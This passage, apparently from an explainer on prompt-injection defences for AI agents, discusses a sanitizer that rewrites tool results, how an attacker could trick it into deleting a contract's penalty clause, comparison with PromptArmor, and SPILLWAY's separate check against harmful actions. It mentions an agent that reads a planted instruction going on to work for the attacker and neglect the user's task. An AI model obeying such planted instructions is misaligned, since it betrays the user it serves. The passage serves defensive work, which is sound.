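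A misled editor could also do harm just by deleting text. If someone tricked it into treating a penalty clause in a contract as a planted instruction, it would remove the clause and the agent would summarise the contract without it. Withholding the whole contract would at least show the agent that something was missing. A placeholder for the deleted clause would also show this, but the sanitizer in these tests doesn't have to leave one.

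An editor can't invent text if it can only mark passages for ordinary software to delete. PromptArmor works roughly like this, but it did much worse than the sanitizer against the stronger attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitizer did better partly because it rewrites the whole result, which also allows it to introduce errors.

*SPILLWAY* relies on a separate check, rather than its editor, to prevent harm. This check stops the harmful action even if the agent has read a planted instruction. *SPILLWAY* includes the editor because an agent that has read such an instruction may go on working for the attacker and neglect the user's task.
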